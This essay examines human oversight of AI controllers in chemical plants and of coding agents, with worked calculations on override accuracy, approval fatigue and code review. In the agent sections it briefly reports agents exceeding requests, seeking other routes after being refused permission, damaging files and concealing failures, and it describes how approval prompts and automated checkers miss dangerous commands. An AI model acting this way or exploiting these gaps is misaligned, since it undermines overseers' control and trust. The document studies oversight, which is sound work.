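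According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, engineers trained and tested the agents in a detailed simulator, then introduced them one part of the unit at a time before connecting them to the existing control system. They left that system's safety functions and interlocks intact. The article doesn't identify the valves or set points the agents may change. Operators report far fewer manual interventions, which implies they still intervene sometimes. The project's preliminary results show reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam use and about 5 per cent in electricity use.

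Engineer Live also writes that FKDPP agents can adapt to situations outside their training. In its own definition, Yokogawa qualifies this claim with "to a certain extent". The qualification matters because operators have to decide when a situation is beyond what the agents can adapt to.

Until recently, each such project needed its own engineering. Yokogawa (2023) sold FKDPP as a service for edge controllers, small computers installed near the equipment. Donepudi and colleagues describe a separate station that exchanges data with the main control system. In an article about the AI's use at a Japanese semiconductor plant, ISA, the automation society, reported that many potential buyers were sceptical and wanted to see it working elsewhere first.

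On 19 November 2026, Yokogawa began selling CENTUM R7.02, a version of its control system that includes AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). The details come from *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an article that AI agents wrote and published without human review. An "AI control block" runs in the same field controller as the PID loops and computes commands from an FKDPP model. The company that runs the plant evaluates the model before putting it into service. Operators follow the block from their usual screens, as they would a PID loop.

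A familiar display makes an AI control block easier to supervise in ordinary running, because operators know where to look and how to take over. It may also lead operators to think they understand the block as well as they understand a PID loop. Both would show a set point, a measurement and a command, but only the PID loop's command follows from the set point and measurement, their recent history and three constants. CENTUM's designers could reduce this risk by marking AI blocks clearly and showing when readings are unlike the training data.

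Le Fil IA reports that Yokogawa has installed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, so many plants could adopt AI control. That figure does not show how many will, or for which valves. European law may treat similar control software differently from plant to plant. Le Fil IA reports that software that only optimises a process is not a safety component under the EU's AI Act unless its failure would endanger people, so the classification will depend on each site's risk analysis.

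### Recommending and acting

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical business, gives its models less authority. At its sites in Marl and Antwerp, the models recommend operating conditions on a dashboard, and operators decide whether to adopt them. One application separates 1-butene, a raw material for plastics, from similar molecules. Operators used to keep a safety margin in product quality, which required extra steam. The models help them run closer to the specification.

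Evonik says its engineers began with a conventional simulation based on physics and chemistry and checked it against operating data. They ran it for more than a million scenarios, then trained AI models to reproduce the results in seconds instead of hours. The company chose this method because historical data cover only a fraction of a plant's possible states. Engineers can also check a disputed recommendation by running the original simulation for the same conditions. This shows whether the AI model has reproduced the simulation accurately, but a recommendation that passes could still be wrong, because the simulation may not match the plant.

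Evonik reports that steam consumption per unit of product fell by around 6 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8 per cent. A published study by the company's researchers, summarised in Chemical Processing, found that daily steam use fell by an average of 6 per cent after the dashboard was introduced in late 2024. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a change in feedstock, but the result suggests that a company can save a useful amount of energy without letting the model control any equipment.

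On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the dashboard is at about level 4, where the computer suggests an option and the person does the rest. Chemical Processing reports that Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the results to the control system. Automatic transfer would raise the level to 5 if operators had to approve each change, and to 6 or higher if they did not.

Honeywell's Experion Cognition is intended to do more than FKDPP, which took over the routine adjustment of two valves at Yokkaichi and left abnormal situations to people. Experion Cognition is meant to detect abnormal situations early and respond to them on the operator's behalf, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition* (2026). Honeywell expects this to widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced staff run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. It demonstrated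 the system as a proof of concept in 2026 at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, and Borouge sees potential for a significant increase in efficiency.

There is a good case for software that helps operators diagnose faults. Experienced operators are retiring, an alarm flood can overwhelm anyone, and some faults develop too fast for a person to respond. Software that recognises a blocked outlet within a minute could have prevented the explosion at Milford Haven. But an operator who relies on the software's knowledge may not be able to tell when it is wrong. Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, warn that operators in highly automated plants may have to intervene only after a situation has exceeded what the automation can handle, and may be unable to tell whether a malfunction or a cyberattack caused it.

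Suppose each unit of a plant has 100 abnormal situations a year, and the agents resolve 95 of them. An operator who used to look after one unit and now looks after four handles 20 situations a year instead of 100, all of them ones the agents could not resolve. A veteran who has dealt with hundreds of easier cases might manage them, but a newcomer would not have had that practice. Companies that hire less experienced operators because of the agents therefore need to provide someone else for them to call on, or a safe automatic shutdown.

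### Explaining a policy with SHAP

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, tried to make a learned controller for a factory's air compressors easier to understand. They trained it in a simulation based on the ideal gas law, and it used about 4 per cent less energy than the controller installed in the real system. Its neural network has a memory of earlier readings, so it can give different commands even when the readings on the screen are identical.

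The reward is much easier to read than the network. It subtracts three costs: electricity, switching compressors on and off too often, and excess pressure. With a penalty coefficient α, the cost of excess pressure is

α · max(0, actual pressure / reference pressure − 1)

The penalty is 0.1·α at 10 per cent above the reference pressure and zero at any pressure below it. Lower pressure also saves electricity, so none of these three terms directly penalises letting the pressure fall too far. The lower limit has to come from elsewhere, such as a hard boundary in the simulator. An engineer can discover this by reading one line, without examining the network.

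Bezold and colleagues fed the network invented situations, including extreme ones, and checked whether its commands made physical sense. They measured how much a small change in each input altered the command. They also used SHAP, a method based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among cooperating players. SHAP treats the inputs as the players and the difference between the command and its usual value as the payoff. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes.

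The table shows how fast two invented policies would run a compressor, as a percentage of full speed.

| Readings | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure and forecast demand both as usual | 50 | 50 |
| Low pressure only | 60 | 67.5 |
| High forecast only | 55 | 62.5 |
| Low pressure and high forecast | 80 | 80 |

For policy A, low pressure adds 10 points if it is counted before the high forecast and 25 if it is counted after, an average of 17.5. The forecast adds 5 if it is counted first and 20 if it is counted second, an average of 12.5. The two averages add up to the rise from 50 to 80. An operator puzzled by the high speed would learn that the policy was responding to both readings, and slightly more to the pressure.

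The attributions for policy B are also 17.5 and 12.5, but if the forecast returns to normal while the pressure stays low, policy A slows the compressor to 60 per cent and policy B to 67.5. An operator therefore can't tell from the attributions for a single command what the policy will do next. Bezold and colleagues partly deal with this by also plotting the attributions across many situations and averaging them to find which inputs matter most overall. Pressure and forecast demand dominated, as an engineer would hope, while the state of individual compressors mattered less.

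These tests help engineers check a policy before they install it. If outdoor humidity had dominated the commands for no physical reason, the engineers would have known to look for a mistake in the training. During operation, attributions could also help an operator diagnose a strange command faster by showing which reading led to it. But they don't show whether the command is a good one. To judge that, the operator would also need to know what would happen under a different command, which a predictive controller's forecast can at least estimate.

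Attributions may be least informative in unusual conditions. Bezold and colleagues showed that their policy behaved plausibly in the situations they tried, but they want more research on rare and adversarial situations before anyone fully endorses such policies for safety-critical use. For example, if the pressure gauge sticks at a low value, the policy speeds up the compressor, and SHAP correctly attributes the command to the low pressure reading. The operator still has to find out that the pressure is not low, for instance by reading a second gauge. At Three Mile Island, a light misled the operators even though they knew they were relying on it.

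## How people check opaque recommendations and AI agents

An operator who suspects that a pressure gauge has stuck can read a second gauge, but can't check a learned system's recommendation by tracing how the system produced it. This is true of good and bad recommendations alike. A safe valve position and a dangerous one look the same on the screen, so the operator has to tell them apart without following the system's reasoning.

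Operators can also compare an output with independent measurements, which would have exposed the false valve reading at Milford Haven. If an action is reversible, they can let it go ahead and watch the result. But often they can only ask whether they would have done the same, and this test fails when the system is better than they are. At Yokkaichi, for example, operators asked for the policy to be stopped, but it kept the column stable.

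### When overriding improves the results

Suppose a person sees every output of a model and can accept or override it. Overriding turns a wrong result into a right one, but also a right result into a wrong one. Write q for the model's error rate, c for the share of its errors that the person catches, and w for the share of its good outputs that the person wrongly overrides. If both mistakes cost the same, checking helps only if

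q·c > (1 − q)·w

The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs when the person catches 60 per cent of the errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the good outputs.

| | Model wrong 10% of the time | Model wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results without checking | 1,000 | 200 |
| Errors caught | 600 | 120 |
| Good outputs wrongly overridden | 180 | 196 |
| Wrong results with checking | 580 | 276 |

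With the same skill, the person reduces the first model's errors by 42 per cent but increases the second's by 38 per cent. Overriding reduces errors overall only when the model's error rate is above about 3.2 per cent. With the second model, which is more accurate, 196 of the 316 overrides are mistakes, but the person may never find out, because nobody sees what would have happened if the rejected output had been used.

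A missed error and a needless override seldom do equal harm. With the better model, checking is worthwhile if a missed error does at least 1.63 times as much harm as a needless override, and in a chemical plant it may do thousands of times as much. The person could also override less readily. If that halved the rate of wrong overrides to 1 per cent and reduced the share of errors caught to 50 per cent, checking the better model would catch 100 errors and cause 98 wrong overrides.

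A company that installs a more accurate model can't assume that c and w will stay the same. The remaining errors are probably harder to spot, so c may fall along with the number of errors.

### Reinforcement-learning advice in a control room

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, tested how people use AI advice. Their participants, 47 chemical engineering graduate students, ran the simulated formaldehyde plant that Amazu and colleagues also used to study alarms. Everyone had procedures on screen, and about half also had a box of AI suggestions. A probabilistic model built from expert knowledge identified the fault and listed the steps to take. When a step required an exact setting, a policy trained by reinforcement learning supplied it.

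An earlier version of the paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), describes a safeguard in which the screen shows the learned model's number only if it falls inside an interval the expert model calculates. Otherwise, the screen shows just the interval. This blocks extreme values, but not a wrong number inside the interval or a mistake that both models share.

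Participants dealt with three faults in runs of 15 to 18 minutes. In the first, a pressure controller failed, and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen into a methanol tank by hand. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and they had to slow a pump while the backup started. The third set off a flood of alarms.

Participants with AI suggestions reacted sooner, recovered the plant faster and followed the prescribed actions more accurately. They also had fewer alarms and reported a lighter workload. However, plant outcomes, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. During the alarm flood, the AI group became less accurate and found the work harder. They struggled to follow the policy's exact numbers when so much else needed attention.

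The paper's results and discussion report lower situation awareness with AI, but its abstract and conclusion report higher awareness. Lower awareness seems more likely, because eye tracking showed that the AI group looked mainly at the suggestions rather than the procedures. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) also warned in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* that awareness may fall as operators come to depend on a system's guidance, but the two teams overlap, so this is not independent confirmation.

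Abbas and colleagues treated the policy's suggestions as optimal and judged participants partly by how closely they followed those suggestions. A participant who accepted every suggestion without thinking would have done well. The experiment shows that good advice makes people faster, but it can't show how many errors they would catch if the advice were bad.

### Whether explanations help people override

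Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, even though a bad explanation could help people notice a bad output.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found an exception in 2023, when they asked people to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance if they made a difficult answer much easier to check. A line drawn through the maze does this because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. Someone checking a valve command gets much less help from a SHAP list of the readings that most influenced it.

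Another approach is to make people think before they see the system's answer, for instance by asking them to decide for themselves first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. People liked these designs least, which may discourage companies from using them.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Together they tended to outperform people alone when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The losses were in decision tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something.

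These experiments mostly tested single recommendations. Newer evidence comes from AI agents, which use a language model to plan a task and then carry it out by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that more transparency may not always make oversight easier, because it also gives people more to read. Anthropic had a related problem with software it built to check its coding agent's commands. Its engineers report in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that the checker performed worse on a test set when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its commands. They removed both, partly so that the agent could not persuade the checker to make a bad decision. This was a test of software, but people also read the agent's account of its own work and may also find it persuasive.

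The newer studies therefore give little reason to revise Vaccaro's result. An explanation is most useful when it lets someone check the output against something outside the system, such as a wall in a maze or the flow in a pipe.

### What an approval prompt leaves out

Automation in refineries took over the routine work and left the exceptions to people, but AI agents are taking on work that consists largely of exceptions. Software bugs differ, so nobody can list in advance every action an agent should take to fix one. Many agents therefore ask for approval before they act, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

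Approval works only if the person can judge the action from what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script. The reports cover only cases where damage occurred, so they don't show how often prompts prevented it.

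Even a clearly worded approval prompt can leave out information the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. Suppose an agent saves a customer list in a project folder in the morning, then asks in the afternoon to share the folder with a supplier. Sharing a project folder is normal, so a user who has forgotten that the agent saved the list there has no reason to refuse.

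Denying an agent permission may not stop it either. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents then look for another way to finish the task. Practitioners also described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more there than they were asked to do.

### Approval fatigue in numbers

People pay less attention as they answer one prompt after another, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of commands if that share were safe.

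Anthropic tested how many dangerous commands people catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The table compares the testers' decisions with those of the automatic checker on the same commands.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
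| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the checker caught 89 per cent. Using both would have raised the number caught only from 937, with the checker alone, to 943. The testers caught just 5 per cent of the commands that the checker missed, so the two tended to miss the same ones.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on code they cared about, and a developer might read a command more carefully if it could delete a year of work. An earlier version of the checker missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic says the checker doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

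Users reject 3 per cent of prompts, so w in the override calculation is at most about 3 per cent if nearly all commands are safe. If c is 13.6 per cent and one command in 1,000 is dangerous, manual approval is worthwhile only if a missed danger does at least 220 times as much harm as a needless refusal. For the earlier version of the checker, which wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary commands, the threshold is about five times. Losing a database could easily be 220 times as harmful as a refused command, so even poor manual review may be better than none. But at five seconds a prompt, a user would spend about ten hours reading for each dangerous command caught.

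Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more approval prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system which asks for fewer approvals can therefore be safer. Suppose a session has 200 commands and the catch rate drops from 17 to 5 per cent after the fiftieth prompt. A user who reviews every command catches 8 per cent of the dangerous ones on average. If a filter forwards only 20 commands, including 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, the user catches 15 per cent of all the dangerous commands.

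However, fewer prompts do not always improve decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. One group chose whether to approve each action, a second left the decisions to a model, and a third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

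The third group had an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than the first. Its members had mostly set their rules to "ask", and they themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The groups differed in several ways, so the study doesn't show why the third group approved more. Perhaps people treat a prompt as a formality when it comes from a rule they set.

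Yan's figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach, over four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed, and so did the frequency of problems. When seven actions in 18 are improper, people learn to look for them, whereas a tester who has seen dozens of harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless too.

Approval rates also leave out people who watch an agent and step in. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's agent let it run without approval prompts in about 20 per cent of sessions. Blockchain News reports from the same research that this share exceeds 40 per cent by about 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)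 interprets this as oversight changing form rather than disappearing. But interruptions may rise partly because users who have turned off the prompts can no longer use them to refuse an action and have to interrupt instead.

### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) claims that overseeing AI agents gradually damages the abilities that oversight requires. This is a stronger claim than saying that people get tired during long sessions, because tiredness wears off with rest.

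An overseer needs to pay attention, know what the agent is doing and understand the task well enough to judge the result. People who rely on automation practise these abilities less, as Bainbridge argued. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse because they produce plans, commands and reports faster than anyone can read them, and because one person has to supervise the agent while using it. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly. If developers then train new models on those approvals, the models learn to produce reports that are easy to approve, which makes the next overseer's job harder.

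Only part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument is supported by evidence about agents themselves. They cite developers who say they find the work stultifying, and a study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. Those developers relied on the agent's plan to tell them what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed their failures. But much of their evidence for lost ability comes from chatbots, essay writing and older kinds of automation, and they present the training loop as a possibility.

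Boredom and shortcuts are good reasons to worry about how well people oversee agents today, but they don't show that overseers have lost an ability they once had. To find out whether they have, researchers would have to test the same developers before and after months of supervising agents, as Pedersen and colleagues did with endoscopists and AI.

Some people expect users to learn when to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's data partly support the first view. Users reject only 3 per cent of permission prompts but 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes. They may reject many plans for taste rather than safety, but they are evidently still thinking about what the agent does.

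Others hope that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will improve oversight. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that a tired person still has to read this material, and that no interface can fix overwork or inadequate training.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute a third view, that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned agents closely enough with what people want. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such alignment, and they doubt that training on users' ratings would achieve it, because users tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers even when those answers make users less critical. The override calculation supports a weaker version of that view. As errors become rarer, a fallible check on every action eventually does more harm than good, unless the errors are serious. Better agents would therefore justify fewer checks on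 low-stakes, reversible actions, but people could still have good reason to check the deletion of a database.

### Twice the code and less human review

Developers also review an agent's code after it has finished working. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to code review at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from January 2024 to April 2026.

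The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. AI caused only part of this rise, and the researchers' main estimate is that it increased pull requests by about 50%. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| With written comments from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

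The company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11 per cent to about 32 per cent, and the number without human review grew about ninefold. When people did review changes labelled as AI-written, they looked at them more closely. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, these changes received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer to review.

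The share of reverts may have stayed steady because human reviewers had caught few serious errors that tests or AI reviewers would miss. If so, the company lost little by reviewing less. But developers may not yet have noticed some of the errors. He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Their results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence about slow or rare damage. Reviewing also teaches people how the code works, and reverts don't measure the loss of that knowledge.

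Other projects report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific users may account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30 per cent, but others were already reviewing their work less than usual in early 2024, before they had such tools, when the rate was about 50 per cent.

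### Practised judgement

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that people can use systems responsibly without understanding how they work. Their examples are mostly military. An experienced soldier may notice something that no rule mentions and nobody could have put into the training data. Wood and Rebera conclude that someone with good character, practised judgement and a minimum of knowledge about what a system can do may reasonably rely on it. They don't think putting a person in the loop is enough, because that person may be too slow, too poorly informed or too ready to believe the machine. They also regard judgement as a limited resource, which fits the evidence on approval fatigue.

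In one example, a system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a security officer looks at the video and sees no weapon. The officer can't explain the system's mistake but can still recognize it, because the video is independent evidence. This example supports the use of human judgement, but it is an easy case. An operator judging an unfamiliar valve setting may have no comparable evidence.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that it is reliable only if the environment is regular enough to learn and people have had long practice with feedback. A process operator's intuition about a familiar pump meets both conditions, but their intuition about when a new AI system is wrong may meet neither, especially if engineers keep updating the system.

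In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82 per cent of images when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

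In the override calculation, the experienced group has a c of 46 per cent and a w of 18 per cent, so they would improve on the AI's accuracy only if it were wrong more than 28 per cent of the time. For the inexperienced group, the threshold is about 50 per cent. Experience made a large difference, but an AI that was wrong in one case in ten would still have been more accurate without either group. The scoring was strict, because a radiologist who missed the exact category by one step counted as wrong. Only a few of the 27 radiologists were very experienced. Even so, the test shows that experienced people can be strongly influenced by automation bias and can also overrule good advice.

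Practised judgement may be more useful for deciding when to use a system than for checking its outputs one by one. According to Yokogawa, veteran operators halt automatic control when sudden rain cools a plant. They don't need to understand the controller's calculation to do this, because they have seen it perform badly in those conditions. Operators can't build up that experience with a fault that occurs once in ten years, and by then the controller's good record will have given them good reason to leave it on.

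## What effective oversight requires and how to measure it

To find out whether operators could cope if a controller failed, a company has to decide what counts as effective oversight and test for it, because the controller's good record is no evidence that they could.

### Four conditions for one operator

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through, and having fitting intentions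 means wanting to do what the role requires.

Suppose an operator is overseeing a learned policy that sets the steam valve of a distillation column, and the column is slowly filling with liquid. She has causal power if switching to manual lets her cut the feed before the column floods. If the switch only sent a request to an engineer who was asleep, it would be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. A switch that works is still a real option even if using it halts expensive production.

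For epistemic access, she has to know that the level is rising, that the policy isn't correcting it and that cutting the feed will help, but not how the policy computes its commands. She lacks self-control if she has been awake for 20 hours, or if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Her intentions may not fit the role if she loses a bonus whenever production stops, or if she has to justify every override in writing but never has to justify leaving the policy alone. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make people more attentive but can also deter them from overrides they would find hard to explain.

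Causal power and epistemic access largely overlap with the authority, information, means, skill and time that separate effective from formal control. Self-control and fitting intentions are further requirements, because an operator can have all five and still do nothing. Requiring all four conditions at once is also demanding. If each held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 66 per cent of the time. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, since exhaustion tends to weaken several of them together.

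Sterz and colleagues do not specify how much power or knowledge is enough, because this depends on the setting. Their definition is therefore more useful for identifying gaps in oversight than for certifying that oversight is adequate.

Overseers' motivation is easy to overlook. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline cases, the AI's known weaknesses, or answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Focusing on enjoyable answers might keep people willing to do the job, but there is no reason to expect the errors to be among them.

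### Operators, engineers and compliance officers

People other than the operator at the column can also oversee the policy. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a task layer, made up of the work, the AI system and the people who use it, from an oversight layer of people who monitor that work and intervene in it. One person can belong to both. The paper also divides oversight into at least three kinds, which the table applies to the column.

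| Kind of oversight | Invented example | What the intervention changes |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | An operator overrides a steam command | One command, or a short period |
| Systemic | Engineers study a month of records and retrain the policy | Every later command |
| Compliance | A safety officer finds a breach of the plant's permit and demands retraining | What the company must do to keep using the policy |

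Gaube and colleagues distinguish a person's capability to intervene from whether intervening is feasible. Capability includes authority, skill, willingness and a correct understanding of the situation. Feasibility depends on whether an action is available and would address the risk, how often people would have to take it, what it costs, how urgent it is and what harm a mistaken intervention could do. An operator can feasibly correct a valve by hand once a week but not every 30 seconds all night, even though each correction is equally easy. Retraining may be the right remedy for a policy that mishandles a new feedstock, but it takes too long to stop a column from flooding tonight.

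Systemic oversight can shift control away from operators without reducing their formal authority. Suppose the policy issues one command a minute, or 525,600 a year, and operators override 200 of them. A single retraining can change all the others. The operators can still override the policy, but the engineers who retrain it now determine much more of what happens in the column. Woodward described a similar shift in mass production, where planning departments took over decisions from the shop floor. Retraining can also make operators' experience out of date.

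The plant may well be better off, because engineers can see patterns over weeks that nobody would notice in one shift. How much control operators keep depends on whether they help write the reward and whether they can reject a new version after trying it. Gaube and colleagues expect operators to alert the engineers to problems they can't solve themselves. This gives operators influence, but the engineers decide what to do.

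Dividing oversight among more people can also leave gaps in responsibility. Gaube and colleagues made a template from their framework and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that responsibility would be diffused between two designated overseers. The template evidently helps people find such gaps on paper, but nobody has yet shown that using it reduces harm.

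### Interventions that end by themselves

An operator who distrusts a controller often can only let it run or switch it off. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes also letting operators change what the system does for a limited time while it stays ready to resume. A system has intervenability if its interface properly supports such changes. Herrmann's example is the emergency brake assistant in lorries, which may brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the assistant off where this happens and forget to switch it on again. A button that suspended it for a preset time would remove the risk of forgetting.

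Herrmann orders interventions by how much planning they require. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the person does | Example at a distillation column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the automation | Hold the valve still until a rain shower has passed |
| 2 | Takes over detailed control for a while | Set the valve by hand during a pump change |
| 3 | Changes data, a threshold or a rule for the present case | Lower the maximum steam flow for this batch |
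| 4 | Makes such a change to see what happens | Allow a slightly higher level and watch the product quality |
| 5 | Makes a change for a future period | Set a wider safety margin for next week's feedstock |
| 6 | Changes several linked processes | Slow the column and the unit it feeds together |

The interface must show the information people need to decide whether to intervene, including the possible effects of intervening. Everyone affected must be able to see when an intervention starts and ends and who is in control in the meantime, because otherwise a colleague may rely on paused automation. The controls should be as easy to reach as an emergency stop. People must be able to end an intervention quickly and, if necessary, undo its effects. The interface should also let them separately correct what the system senses, what it decides and what it does. For instance, if a level sensor is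 dirty, the operator should be able to replace its reading without changing the policy.

Operators can use some interventions to test how far to trust a system. In one of Herrmann's cases, a maintenance system warns that a pump needs replacing because its pressure fluctuates. An operator ignores the warning to see whether the pump lasts, at little risk because she has a spare ready. She could also raise the warning threshold, then check whether the new threshold would still have caught past failures.

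In a chemical plant, an operator can hand control of a valve back to the system after ten minutes, but that does not undo effects such as a spoiled batch. Automatic resumption could also be dangerous if the operator is still dealing with the fault, so the system should at least warn the operator before it takes over again. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface and that the six levels come from theory, so it is too early to say how much such an interface would improve on a well-designed manual switch.

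If operators keep making the same intervention, Herrmann recommends changing the system permanently. Recording interventions and the operators' reasons for them can therefore give operators influence over retraining. But operators will rarely intervene unless their managers support them when they reject the AI's output.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes some of these conditions compulsory for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, paragraph 1 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse, particularly risks that remain after a company has met the Act's other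 requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those requirements as covering risk management, data, documentation, records, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider (who develops the system) can build these measures in, specify them for the deployer (who uses the system) to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The last column of the table relates each point to Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

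| Point | What overseers must be able to do | Condition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Epistemic access |
| (b) | Remain aware that they may rely on its output too much | Epistemic access and, in part, self-control |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power |
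| (e) | Intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state | Causal power |

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. Exceptions are possible in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

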